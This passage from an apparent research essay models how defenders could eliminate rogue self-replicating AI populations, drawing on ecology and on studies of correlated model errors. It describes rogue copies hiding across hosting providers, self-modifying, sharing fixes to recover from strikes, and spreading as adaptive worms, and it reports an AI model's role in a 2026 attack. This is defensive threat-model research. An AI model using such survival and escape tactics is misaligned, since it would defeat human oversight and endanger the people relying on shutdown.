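The formula (*d*/*b*)^*n* fails when one event can stop many copies at once. Suppose 20 copies survive, all on one rented account, and there is a 30% chance that the provider closes the account before they spread. With *d*/*b* at 0.8, the probability of extinction is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.012, or about 31%, whereas the formula alone would give 1.2%. Adding another 20 copies on the same account would reduce the risk only to 30%.

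Artzy-Randrup and colleagues compare shared risks to a coin that lands heads 80% of the time on some days and 20% on others. Every member of the population flips the same weighted coin, so many flips no longer average out the bad luck. Ovaskainen and Meerson report that, in standard models, the expected survival time rises exponentially with the number of individuals the environment can support if conditions are stable, but only as a power of that number if conditions undergo strong random changes.

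A larger population gives no protection against an event that stops every running copy. If such events occur once a month on average, the chance of avoiding one for three months is about 5%, whether there are 20 copies or 20,000. After such an event, the population could return only from a stored copy.

Identical software makes such events more likely. Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that if every copy of a virus behaves the same way, a countermeasure aimed at that behaviour could eliminate them all, including copies that differ in appearance. A rogue AI population could have shared weaknesses too, such as a single wallet that pays for every server. So a large population of copies can be fragile in a way that (*d*/*b*)^*n* does not account for.

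Local disasters are a less certain danger, since defenders can't assume that the few surviving copies are all in one place. The last heath hens all lived on one island, but the few copies in the Palisade chain were spread over four countries.

Spreading out also carries risks. *Extinction time in growth models subject to geometric catastrophes* (2021) compares one colony with several. Several colonies face more disasters in total, and a disaster wipes out a small colony more easily, but the population survives if any colony does. Whether spreading out helps depends on how fast colonies grow, how many members survive a disaster and how the survivors spread. It probably helps software more often than it helps animals, since a single copy can start a new group.

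Repeated disasters do more damage than average growth suggests. In *Catastrophe-dispersion models in random and varying environments across generations* (2026), a population's long-term fate depends on the average of the logarithm of its growth factor. If a population triples one week and loses 80% of its copies the next, its average weekly growth factor is 1.6, but it ends up with only 60% of the copies it started with.

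### A model in which copies need each other

The passenger pigeon numbered about 4 billion in the nineteenth century, and the last one died in 1914. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues explain that the birds relied on large flocks to avoid predators and to find food and breeding sites. As hunting and deforestation thinned the flocks, the remaining birds became easier prey. This is an Allee effect, named after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, who found with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

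A running copy can duplicate its file without help from other copies, but it needs a machine to run the duplicate on. If suitable machines are hard to get, copies that work together may be able to get them when a single copy could not. Crawley and Tanaka (October 2026) model this possibility mathematically in *Ecology of AI Agents*.

They begin with copies that work alone. In each round, which lasts a time τ, every running copy makes one attempt to add others. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a success adds κ copies on average. The population also loses a fraction μ of its members in each round. So

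τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ).

The population grows if *q* is larger than μ/κ. Additions and losses are both proportional to its size, *N*, so there is no critical size, and a single copy can multiply under the same conditions as 10,000 copies.

In the collaborative version, all *N* copies work on one shared attempt in each round, and the probability of success, *p*(*N*), depends on how many there are. A success adds κ*N* copies, as if the group had gained access to a large network where every member could then set up κ more. The equation becomes

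τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*[κ*p*(*N*) − μ].

The break-even probability is still μ/κ, but a large group may reach it when a small one does not.

To find *p*(*N*), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that searching a little deeper solves a fixed share of the cases still unsolved, that each extra level multiplies the work by a constant, and that *N* copies do *N* times as much useful work as one. It follows that

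1 − *p*(*N*) = (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β),

where *N*₀ is a reference size at which the probability of success is *p*₀. The number β, the "collaboration gain", measures how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to the break-even probability, *p*₁ = μ/κ, gives

critical size = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)]^(1/β).

In their example, a laboratory has tested groups of up to 16 agents. A group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, and the break-even probability is 20%. Because β is 0.035, each doubling of the group cuts the failure probability by only 2.4%. The critical size is 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463, so the 16 agents would dwindle even though 500 of the same agents would multiply.

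The effect of a strike depends on how much the population gains and loses each round. Suppose it loses 10% of its copies each round and a success adds 50%, which gives the same break-even probability of 20%. In the example, 10,000 copies would grow by about 4% a round, and 100 copies would shrink by about 2%. A strike that cut the population from 10,000 to 100 would therefore turn growth into decline without making any copy less capable.

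### How far to trust the threshold

The conclusion depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that machines and money never run short, so a success always adds the same number of copies per member. The second is that defenders remove a constant fraction of copies each round. Crawley and Tanaka note that a larger population might attract more attention and lose a larger fraction.

Changes in the loss rate could also create a threshold, even without collaboration. If defenders can remove at most 50 copies a day, a population that would otherwise double daily shrinks if it has fewer than about 72 copies and grows if it has more. This assumes that defenders can still find 50 copies a day when few are left. If a smaller population is harder to find, the threshold could disappear.

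Crawley and Tanaka also tried other assumptions about teamwork, keeping the rest of their example the same. If useful work grows more slowly than the number of copies, as *N*^0.72, the critical size rises to 1,714. If work levels off in large groups, the critical size is about 550. If copies in large groups interfere with each other, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 copies. In that case, a strike that cut the population from 4,000 copies to 2,000 would turn decline into growth. But this requires congestion that the copies cannot avoid, and they could usually avoid it by leaving some members idle or splitting into separate groups.

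Like many growth models, this one tracks averages. If each round ended in a single success or failure for the whole group, most populations of 463 would shrink, for the same reason that alternating good and bad weeks can reduce a population. If each failure cut the population by 10% and each success increased it by 50%, the typical population would break even at about 1,900 copies.

Nobody has measured such a threshold in a real AI population. Crawley and Tanaka used the nearest data they found, OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents, to estimate collaboration gains of 0.025 to 0.069 on a test of attacks on known software flaws and 0.113 to 0.328 on difficult web searches. Putting these values into their example gives critical sizes from nearly 1,800 down to 23. Each estimate uses only three group sizes, and neither test involved adding new running copies. Crawley and Tanaka treat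 the results as a check that the formula is plausible, which seems right.

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested much larger groups of agents on ordinary programming, giving them six hours to rebuild complex programs from scratch. On the five hardest tasks in their benchmark, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.31% with one agent to 28.78% with 128. On one task, rebuilding a document converter, it rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024. The increase from 128 to 1,024 agents therefore added only about four percentage points.

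Other results cast doubt on whether useful work rises in proportion to the number of agents. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group of o3-mini agents from 10 to 20 raised completed tasks from about 103 to 187 but lowered a measure of efficiency from 95% to 47%. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent processed the least text in groups of about eight and more in larger groups. Neither study rules out a threshold, but both make it harder to guess where one would be.

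### What a threshold would mean for a second strike

If a threshold exists, the first strike only has to push the population below it, and a second strike could then eliminate the survivors by making conditions slightly worse. In the example, increasing losses from 10% to 12% of copies per round raises the threshold from 463 copies to about 2,000.

Defenders might also cut communication between the survivors. Splitting a thousand cooperating copies into ten isolated groups of 100 would put every group below the threshold of 463. Neither measure would stop 10,000 cooperating copies from growing, but either could work on a much smaller population, which is the pattern extinction therapy relies on.

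A population below the threshold would not shrink quickly, however. With the same gains and losses, 100 copies would take about 54 rounds to fall to 16. Chance also blurs the threshold, as Ovaskainen and Meerson explain, so a group just below it might still recover.

Destroying a few coordinators might weaken a group more than destroying many other copies. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that a group's performance depended mainly on the agent that coordinated it. But if all the copies run the same model, another can take over the role. In the 1,024-agent run that Zhan and colleagues describe, several agents shared the same specialised roles, and some took over work after others had failed.

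The main objection is that the threshold disappears once a lone copy can sustain growth. Suppose β is still 0.035 and the break-even probability is still 20%. If a lone copy succeeds 10% of the time, the threshold is about 29 copies. At 15% it falls to about 6, and at 20% there is no threshold.

Current models may already have passed this point on easy targets. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.6-27B working alone succeeded in about a third of its attempts. If each attempt takes an hour and each success adds one copy, the break-even probability is 20% when defenders stop each copy after five hours on average, and one in 240 when they take 10 days. A threshold is therefore likely to matter only against strong defences, where single copies nearly always fail but large groups sometimes succeed.

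Better models may also gain less from teamwork. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations and found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. However, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, note that the statistical relationship behind the 45% figure did not hold under a stricter correction. In their own customer-service tests, teams did worse than single agents in 12 of 13 valid comparisons, but they could not establish whether the benefit of teamwork falls as models improve.

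A lone survivor may also have help that a count of members leaves out. Crawley and Tanaka count a controlling agent and its internal subagents as one member when they act as one system, so a single copy with enough computing power can run its own team of subagents. It might also have kept notes on what the larger group discovered, in which case the attack would shrink the population without removing that knowledge.

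A second strike could be worthwhile even if there is no threshold. Patil and colleagues deliberately left Allee effects out of their cancer model, yet two strikes could drive the simulated tumours extinct because few of the remaining cells could resist the second treatment. The same argument applies to a rogue AI population only if the surviving copies share a weakness that the second strike can exploit.

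## How diverse a copied population is before and after a strike

A population's diversity after a strike depends on its diversity before the strike and on whether the strike stopped copies at random or missed a particular kind.

### Random losses

Biologists measure genetic variety in two main ways. One is *gene diversity*, the chance that two copies of a gene picked at random differ. The other is the number of versions of the gene that exist, however rare. Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman (2024) explain in *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* that a population crash usually reduces the second much more than the first.

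The arithmetic is short for copies that do not mate. Let *H* be the chance that two random members of a large population differ in some trait, and suppose that *n* members survive at random. Pick one survivor, then pick again from all *n*. With probability 1/*n* the same copy comes up twice, so there is no difference. Otherwise the two picks are random members of the original population, and they differ with probability *H*. The survivors' gene diversity is therefore, on average,

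(1 − 1/*n*)*H*.

A variant that a fraction *p* of the original copies had disappears only if all *n* survivors lack it. It remains with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Random survivors | Gene diversity kept | Chance of keeping a variant that 1% of copies had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 300 | 99.7% | 95% |

Animals that mate show the same pattern. *Maintenance of Genetic Diversity in an Introduced Island Population of Guanacos* simulated a population of guanacos, wild relatives of the llama, crashing from 10,000 to 15. The average number of variants per gene fell by about 29%, but gene diversity fell by only 3.5%. *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!*, a study of a failed attempt to remove rats from Henderson Island in the South Pacific, notes that a brief crash causes a detectable loss of gene diversity only if fewer than about ten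 animals survive.

Rare variants are the main threat to the success of a second strike. Suppose the second strike stops every copy except those with a certain trait, which 1% of copies had at the start. In a population of 10,000, about 100 copies would have the trait, so the second strike would fail if defenders used it alone. If a first strike leaves ten random survivors, there is about a 90% chance that none of them has the trait, in which case the second strike stops them all. With 100 survivors, the chance is 37%.

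Extinction therapy relies on this effect, which occurs even though the ten survivors keep 90% of the original gene diversity. But the effect works only against rare traits. If half of the original copies had the protective trait, the chance that all ten survivors lacked it would be about one in a thousand.

A population that stays small keeps losing variety, because some lineages die out and copies of others replace them. Ten copies that went through ten complete rounds of random replacement would keep about 35% of their gene diversity. However, a short, severe crash removes more rare variants than a long, mild one. Allendorf and colleagues cite an experiment that put fruit flies through one or the other over 57 generations. Both groups lost similar amounts of gene diversity, but the severe-crash group kept fewer variants. This result favours one hard first strike over gradual attrition,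 provided the strike hits copies more or less at random.

### Strikes that miss one kind of copy

A real strike would probably not be random. If defenders clear every data centre they know about, the survivors will be the copies that were running elsewhere.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 copies run on well-hidden servers, and the first strike stops 99.5% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. About 50 of each survive. Hidden copies rise from 1% of the population to half, so the chance that two random copies differ in this trait rises from 2% to 50%. The strike removes 99% of the population but makes the remaining copies more diverse, at least in the trait that affected their survival.

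If the strike stopped every copy except the hidden ones, the survivors would have no diversity in this trait, because all of them would be hidden. That uniformity would not help defenders if their second strike also depended on finding servers.

A selective strike on a population that reproduces by copying, without mating, can also remove variety in traits that defenders never targeted, unless the copies have been sending one another their tools. Whatever else the hidden copies have in common survives with them. If all 100 descend from one copy that had rewritten its communication program, every survivor may have the rewritten program, even though the strike had nothing to do with communication. Mating would have spread the program among copies with other traits.

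A general measure of diversity can miss the differences that affect survival. *Increased Adaptive Variation Despite Reduced Overall Genetic Diversity* describes an invasive species that had less genetic diversity overall but more of the variation that helps it adapt. Similarly, defenders who counted all the differences between surviving AIs would learn little about how many of them the next strike would miss.

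### Layers in which copies can differ

Copies of one model start with the same weights, so their gene diversity in that respect is zero, and a strike would remove almost no diversity. The survivors would be genetically uniform, as extinction therapy assumes, but the population would have been just as uniform before the strike.

Copies with identical weights can still use different programs, have different memories, and run on machines thousands of miles apart. The table below separates five layers of a running copy. It is based on reasoning about how strikes work, since nobody has tested them on a population of copies.

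| Layer | How copies come to differ | Strikes that the difference may defeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Further training, or a different original model | Inputs that make a particular model fail or stop |
| Tools and code | Copies install or rewrite programs | Blocking one program, or repairing the flaw it exploits |
| Memory | Copies record different logins, contacts and warnings | Cancelling known logins, or repeating a trick that some copies have already seen |
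| Current strategy | Copies make different choices, partly by chance | Traps for one course of action |
| Hosting | Copies use different machines, providers and countries | Power cuts, account closures and seizures |

Some layers change much more easily than others. Two copies have different memories as soon as they start different tasks. Tools can change almost as fast, and according to *The View from Nowhere* (2026), AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves produce a growing population of variants. Changing the weights takes training, which needs more computing power than running the model.

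The layer that matters depends on the strike. Imagine 1,000 copies of one model, spread evenly over 50 hosting providers. Closing one provider's accounts stops 20 copies. An input that makes the model shut itself down could stop all 1,000, if it reached them all and they all reacted the same way. Air and colleagues warn that replicating agents would have no single off switch and would form a physically distributed population. That describes the hosting layer well, but distributing the copies doesn't remove a weakness in the weights they share.

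*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the same weakness in ordinary systems of cooperating agents. If the agents all use one base model, a single malicious prompt or unusual situation can make them all fail at once.

This suggests attacking hosting first, where copies probably differ, and then exploiting a weakness in the weights that they share. A copy that survived the first strike because of where it was running could still be vulnerable to the second, since the first strike would leave the shared weakness as common as before.

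Defenders would have another advantage if they knew which model the population used. They could run the same weights on their own machines and test thousands of possible second strikes before using one, whereas a doctor has no exact copy of a patient to test treatments on.

The difficult part is delivering the input, because it only affects copies that read it, and defenders may not know where the survivors are after the first strike. They might be able to deliver it through a website or code library that the copies use, but copies with different tools or habits might not all use the same ones. Even copies with identical weights may react differently to the same input, because a model's response also depends on its instructions, its memory and chance.

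### How alike language models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers are in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. To score how similar two answers were, they used a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers with similar meanings. Pairs of answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Pairs of answers from the same model to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

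Different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a social media page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated part of Jiang and colleagues' work with 15 newer models. They found almost the same similarity between answers from the same model, 0.805 on average, but they dispute what it means. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas are quite different. Such pairs score about 0.7 on average, and between 20% and 32% of them score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but much of it comes from answering the same question. Neither study compared the models with people.

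Schaeffer and colleagues' count of the metaphors is more useful for thinking about strikes. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. The rest compared it to a wide range of other things, such as a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle, many of which appeared only a few times. If rogue copies chose hiding places in a similar way, a trap at the most popular one would catch all but about 20 of every 100 copies.

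Nobody knows whether copies would vary in the same way when choosing where to hide. That choice has consequences that choosing a metaphor does not, and copies that could all work out the best option might agree more often. But the metaphor example shows how a population with identical weights can still be functionally diverse. That diversity can also return after a strike, since the next 100 copies would again include some that made an unusual choice.

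Instructions can also change the pattern. The most effective rewording of the request that Schaeffer and colleagues tried reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but it did not significantly increase the number of different ideas. A rogue copy that told its descendants to avoid obvious choices might therefore make them somewhat harder to predict.

Studies of errors give more direct evidence of whether models share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and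 so did models with higher accuracy, even when they came from different companies. The remaining mistakes may therefore become more similar as models improve.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned this kind of similarity into an effective number of independent models. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *φ*, that number is

*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*].

Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models at the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question.

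The same problem affects the programs that models write. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of one program in three programming languages. Many versions failed in the same situations. Using different models and languages helped, but the failures were still far from independent. Rogue copies that rewrite their own tools might also end up with different code that has the same flaw.

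These tests measured mistakes that models made on ordinary tasks, whereas defenders would look for the inputs most likely to cause a failure. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) estimated the smallest number of different deliberate attacks that would together break a chosen share of a group of models. This measure of diversity is close to what defenders need to know about a rogue AI population, which is how many strikes it would take to reach the whole population. When the researchers trained different models on answers from the same stronger model, breaking the chosen share took fewer attacks, and the number of attacks fell faster than the models' individual resistance did.

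The attacks made models give harmful answers but did not shut them down. No one knows whether running agents have an equally common weakness that would stop them. The results make it reasonable to look for one, particularly since many public models were trained on the outputs of the same few leading models.

### Clones that thrive in nature

The marbled crayfish is a strong counterexample to the idea that uniform populations are fragile. Every member of this freshwater species is female and lays eggs that develop without fertilisation. *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation* traces all known animals to a population that began in the German aquarium trade in 1995, and *Phylogeographic reconstruction of the marbled crayfish origin* reports very limited genetic differences between animals from different parts of the world.

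The crayfish reached Madagascar around 2005. By 2008 it had spread widely around the capital, according to *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar*. It now occupies more than 100,000 square kilometres there, in several kinds of habitat.

Biologists call such cases the *genetic paradox* of invasive species. *Surviving the Squeeze*, a study of lizards that invaded Ohio, breaks the paradox into three parts. The newcomers have less genetic diversity than the population they came from, they spread anyway, and they adapt to their new surroundings despite seeming to lack the variation to do so. Clones are especially good invaders, partly because they don't use resources to produce males. *Unravelling the Paradox of Loss of Genetic Variation during Invasion* cites a finding that clones are more than four times as common among invertebrate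 pests as one would expect.

There is some doubt about how often the paradox occurs. *The Role of Genetic Factors in the Differential Invasion Success* points out that many invaders lost no diversity, or met no serious new challenge. In its own comparison of two marsh grasses in China, the species that succeeded was more diverse than the one that failed. But these explanations don't easily account for the crayfish, which has almost no genetic diversity and lives in very different places.

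*Rapid Epigenetic Adaptation in Animals and Its Role in Invasiveness* proposes that the crayfish adapts by changing how its genes work, without changing the genes themselves. Copies of an AI model could do something similar by changing their memories and tools while keeping the same weights. If so, having identical weights would do little to stop the copies from spreading across many kinds of machine.

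A clone can still be vulnerable to a well-chosen attack. The crayfish met varied conditions in Madagascar, but nobody had selected them to exploit its weaknesses, as defenders would when attacking a rogue AI population. *No genetic erosion after five generations for Impatiens glandulifera populations*, a study of an invasive plant, notes that several invasive species have spread rapidly and then collapsed, possibly because they had too little diversity to cope when conditions changed. The cause of those collapses is uncertain, but they are consistent with the idea that a clone can look healthy for years and be vulnerable to one specific change.

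Uniformity among survivors is therefore poor evidence that they will struggle to regrow. It is better evidence that a second strike that works on one of them will work on all of them, but only if the strike targets something they actually share.

### Several founding models

A rogue AI population could begin with more than one model. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, an internal research model acted alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's technical report. Newly leaked or released models could also join later and add diversity. *Tracking the North American Asian Longhorned Beetle Invasion With Genomics* notes a similar effect in invasive species, where repeated introductions can restore diversity that was lost when a few individuals founded the population.

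Random losses would barely reduce the number of founding models unless very few copies survived. If five models were equally common and ten random copies survived, an average of 4.5 models would remain.

But attacking five models does not necessarily require five different strikes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers or model families in a group may overstate its diversity. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that in simulated financial markets with misleading information, agents failed together, which made the market's tracking error five to seven times the baseline.

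Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether statements were true. If the two models wrongly accept a false statement with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

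Two models would share some errors even if their errors were completely independent. If each model falls for 30% of tricks, a correlation of 0.36 means that both fall for 16.6% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 14.5%. Gorbett and colleagues measured the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal states. Shared mistakes fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, they rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

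Applied to strikes, the formula implies that mixing models does little to protect a population from an attack that works well on each model separately. If an attack has a 95% chance of stopping each of two models, it has at least a 90% chance of stopping both, however correlated the two outcomes are.

A population of many different models is harder to defeat with one attack. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from the similarities between pairs of models. Each of the other problems, nearly 95% of the total, was solved by at least one model. If strikes worked like these problems, most would fail to defeat at least one model, and the few that defeated every model would be very valuable to defenders.

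The population may also lose some variety before any strike, because models that replicate faster come to outnumber slower ones. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of its attempts to replicate and Qwen3.6-35B in 13%. Suppose a population begins with equal numbers of each, every copy makes one attempt an hour, and no copies stop. After a day there would be about 50 copies of the faster model for each copy of the slower one. If a random strike then left ten survivors, there would be only an 18% chance that they included any copy of the slower model.

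But if the first strike exploited a weakness that only the faster model had, the slower one would survive and take over the faster one's machines. Extinction therapy is designed for the same situation in a tumour. Defenders who knew that both models were present could prepare an attack on the slower one in advance and use it before that model became common.

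## How quickly self-modification restores variety

Survivors that lack a trait they need may still acquire it. In evolutionary rescue by a new variant, a declining population must produce that variant before it dies out. AI systems can change themselves on purpose, so the survivors of a first strike might not stay low in diversity for long.

### The chance of rescue by a new variant

Suppose a strike leaves *N* copies in conditions where they can't keep up their numbers, for example because defenders now remove copies faster than new ones start. Their number falls by a fraction *r* in each generation, which is roughly the time a copy takes to replace itself. In each generation, a fraction *u* of the copies change in a way that lets them grow again. Before the population dies out, the expected number of these rescuing variants is

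*Nu* + *Nu*(1 − *r*) + *Nu*(1 − *r*)² + … = *Nu*/*r*.

Most of them fail. Each starts as a single copy, and although its line grows by a fraction *s* per generation on average, bad luck can end the line while it is small. When *s* is small, the line survives with a probability of about 2*s*, an approximation that goes back to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. The expected number of successful variants is therefore 2*Nus*/*r*. If they arise independently, the chance of getting none is exp(−2*Nus*/*r*), and the chance of rescue is

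*P* ≈ 1 − exp(−2*Nus*/*r*).

Orr and Unckless (2014) use the same reasoning in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*. Their *s* is the variant's advantage over the declining copies, so their *s* − *r* corresponds to *s* here.

With 100 survivors and *s* and *r* both 0.1, the chance of rescue is about 0.02% if one copy in a million becomes a rescuing variant each generation, and about 86% if one in a hundred does. The two populations are the same size when the strike ends and could be equally diverse.

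The 86% is approximate because 0.1 is rather large for Haldane's rule. A more exact method in *Surviving environmental change* (Tanaka and Wahl, 2022) gives 83%. If copies start and stop at random times, as in the earlier calculation of chance losses, a lone variant's line survives about half as often, and the chance of rescue is about 60%. These differences are small compared with the effect of *u*.

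The rate also affects how much a first strike achieves by removing existing variants. Orr and Unckless show that existing variants are more likely than new ones to rescue a population if they make up more than *u*/*r* of it at the start. At the lower rate, that threshold is one in 100,000, so a single copy with the right trait among the 100 would matter far more than all the new mutations. At the higher rate, the threshold is 10%, so most of the danger would remain even if the first strike had removed every rare variant.

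Existing diversity measurably improves survival in bacteria, where new variants are rare. *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* describes an experiment that varied the genetic diversity of bacterial populations while keeping their size the same. Diverse populations were more likely to survive an otherwise lethal antibiotic. This supports the reasoning behind extinction therapy, but only for organisms that can't redesign themselves.

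Defenders might not notice a rescue at first. Suppose one of the 100 survivors already has the right trait and its line doesn't die out early by chance. Orr and Unckless's method implies that the population would, on average, shrink for about 15 generations to a low of about 45 copies, about half of which would have the trait.

Tanaka and Wahl found that the risk of extinction can be highest for populations of intermediate size rather than the smallest ones. In a population that has been small for a long time, chance may have spread a slightly harmful trait to every member, and that trait may turn out to be the one they need to survive. This is unlikely to help a rogue AI population that has only just become small.

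### How self-modification differs from mutation

A copy of an AI system can read an error message, work out why something failed, and change the part responsible, whereas mutations arise regardless of the problem an organism faces. This ability should raise *u*, although nobody has measured by how much for a population under attack.

A copy can also test a change before relying on it and undo it if it does harm, whereas an animal can't undo a harmful mutation. Qu and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent monitors its own performance, proposes an update, tests it in isolation, puts it into use and reverses it if performance drops.

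Finally, one copy can send a successful change to all the others. In the formula, a new variant has only a 2*s* chance of survival because it begins as a single copy. If 50 copies adopted the change at once, their lines would be very unlikely to all die out by chance. With immediate sharing, the chance of rescue could therefore approach the chance of at least one useful discovery, which is 1 − exp(−*Nu*/*r*).

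| Rescuing changes per copy per generation | Chance of rescue without sharing | Upper limit with immediate sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 86% | More than 99.9% |

These figures again assume 100 survivors, with *s* and *r* both set to 0.1. Sharing helps most at the middle rate, where the population will probably find something useful but a lone copy would probably fail to pass it on. Sharing requires the survivors to communicate, which a strike might prevent, at least until they found another channel.

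Sharing modifications makes the copies more alike. If all 100 survivors install the same new communication program, they escape the first problem but also acquire any flaw in that program. Self-modification can therefore rescue a population without restoring its variety. Defenders would then need to find a weakness in the new program, but one might still be enough to attack every copy.

### From new instructions to new models

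*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improving agents into those that update the model's weights and those that change what surrounds the model, such as its instructions, memory, tools and control program. It describes changes around the model as usually faster and easier to reverse, and weight updates as slower but giving more stable improvements.

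The quickest change is a new line in a copy's instructions or notes. The model can write one in a single response, which usually takes seconds and requires almost no compute. Other copies can use the line as soon as they read it.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a population can spread by adapting its behaviour, without changing its model. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Conventional worms have a fixed set of methods, so repairing a few flaws can stop every copy. Guan and colleagues built a worm that used a language model to devise a separate approach for each machine, and ran it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 varied machines. In seven days without human help, it spread to 20.4 machines on average, or 62% of the network. The chains of copies were 5.1 generations long on average, and the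 longest had seven.

All the copies relied on the same model, so the worm did not need diverse weights to work on diverse machines. But the researchers had given the machines known weaknesses, and they measured how the worm spread, not how it recovered from a strike. Many machines also lacked the chips to run the model and sent their prompts to the few that had them. A strike on those few could have disabled the copies on many others.

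Changes to tools and code take longer, because the agent has to write a program and check that it works. The best-known experiment, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), started with one coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from its archive and had it rewrite part of its own code, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The system then tested the new version on programming tasks and kept it if it could still edit code.

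One improvement the agents made let them replace a few lines of a file instead of rewriting the whole file. Another made them attempt a task several times and choose the best answer. On SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, the best agent went from solving 20% of the tasks to 50%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine develops each line of agents separately, so a tool invented in one line may never reach the others. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents share their code changes and records of their failures. Their best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. It had eight of the nine most useful new tools, while the best agent from the separate lines had five. The separate lines had also discovered the other four, but those tools never reached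 the best agent there.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also compares agents from different lines. If one agent solves a task that another fails, the second examines what the first did and adapts the useful part to its own code. The system used Qwen3.6-35B, which has publicly available weights and succeeded in 13% of its replication attempts in the Palisade tests. After 24 rewrites, the system solved 93% of a set of Polyglot tasks, which cover several programming languages. Without these comparisons, it solved 75%.

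| System and test | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Time or cost of one run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20% | 50% | About 2 weeks and $22,000 |
| Group-Evolving Agents, SWE-bench | 20% | 71% | About $13,000 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 68% | 78% | 96 hours on eight H100 chips |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 51% | 93% | 40 hours on eight H100 chips |

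The systems used different models and sets of tasks, so the rows don't show which method is best. Group-Evolving Agents also switched to a stronger model partway through, which probably explains some of its improvement. But the cost has clearly fallen. At the chip prices in the Palisade study, the 40-hour run would cost about $800–1,300, less than renting an A100 for each of 100 copies for a day.

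That run produced one rewrite every 100 minutes on average. Under the easy conditions of the Palisade tests, a population could grow from 100 copies to 10,000 in about 20 hours, half the time the run took. The population could therefore regain its size before the copies had made large improvements to their tools. If defences slowed copying to one doubling a day, the improvements would come first.

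An agent can also rewrite the process by which it improves itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested this on several kinds of task, including predicting which research papers conferences would accept and designing rewards for training robots. The agents built memories and ways to track their performance, which helped them improve at a new task, grading mathematics solutions. The researchers say their results do not establish that improvement can keep accelerating.

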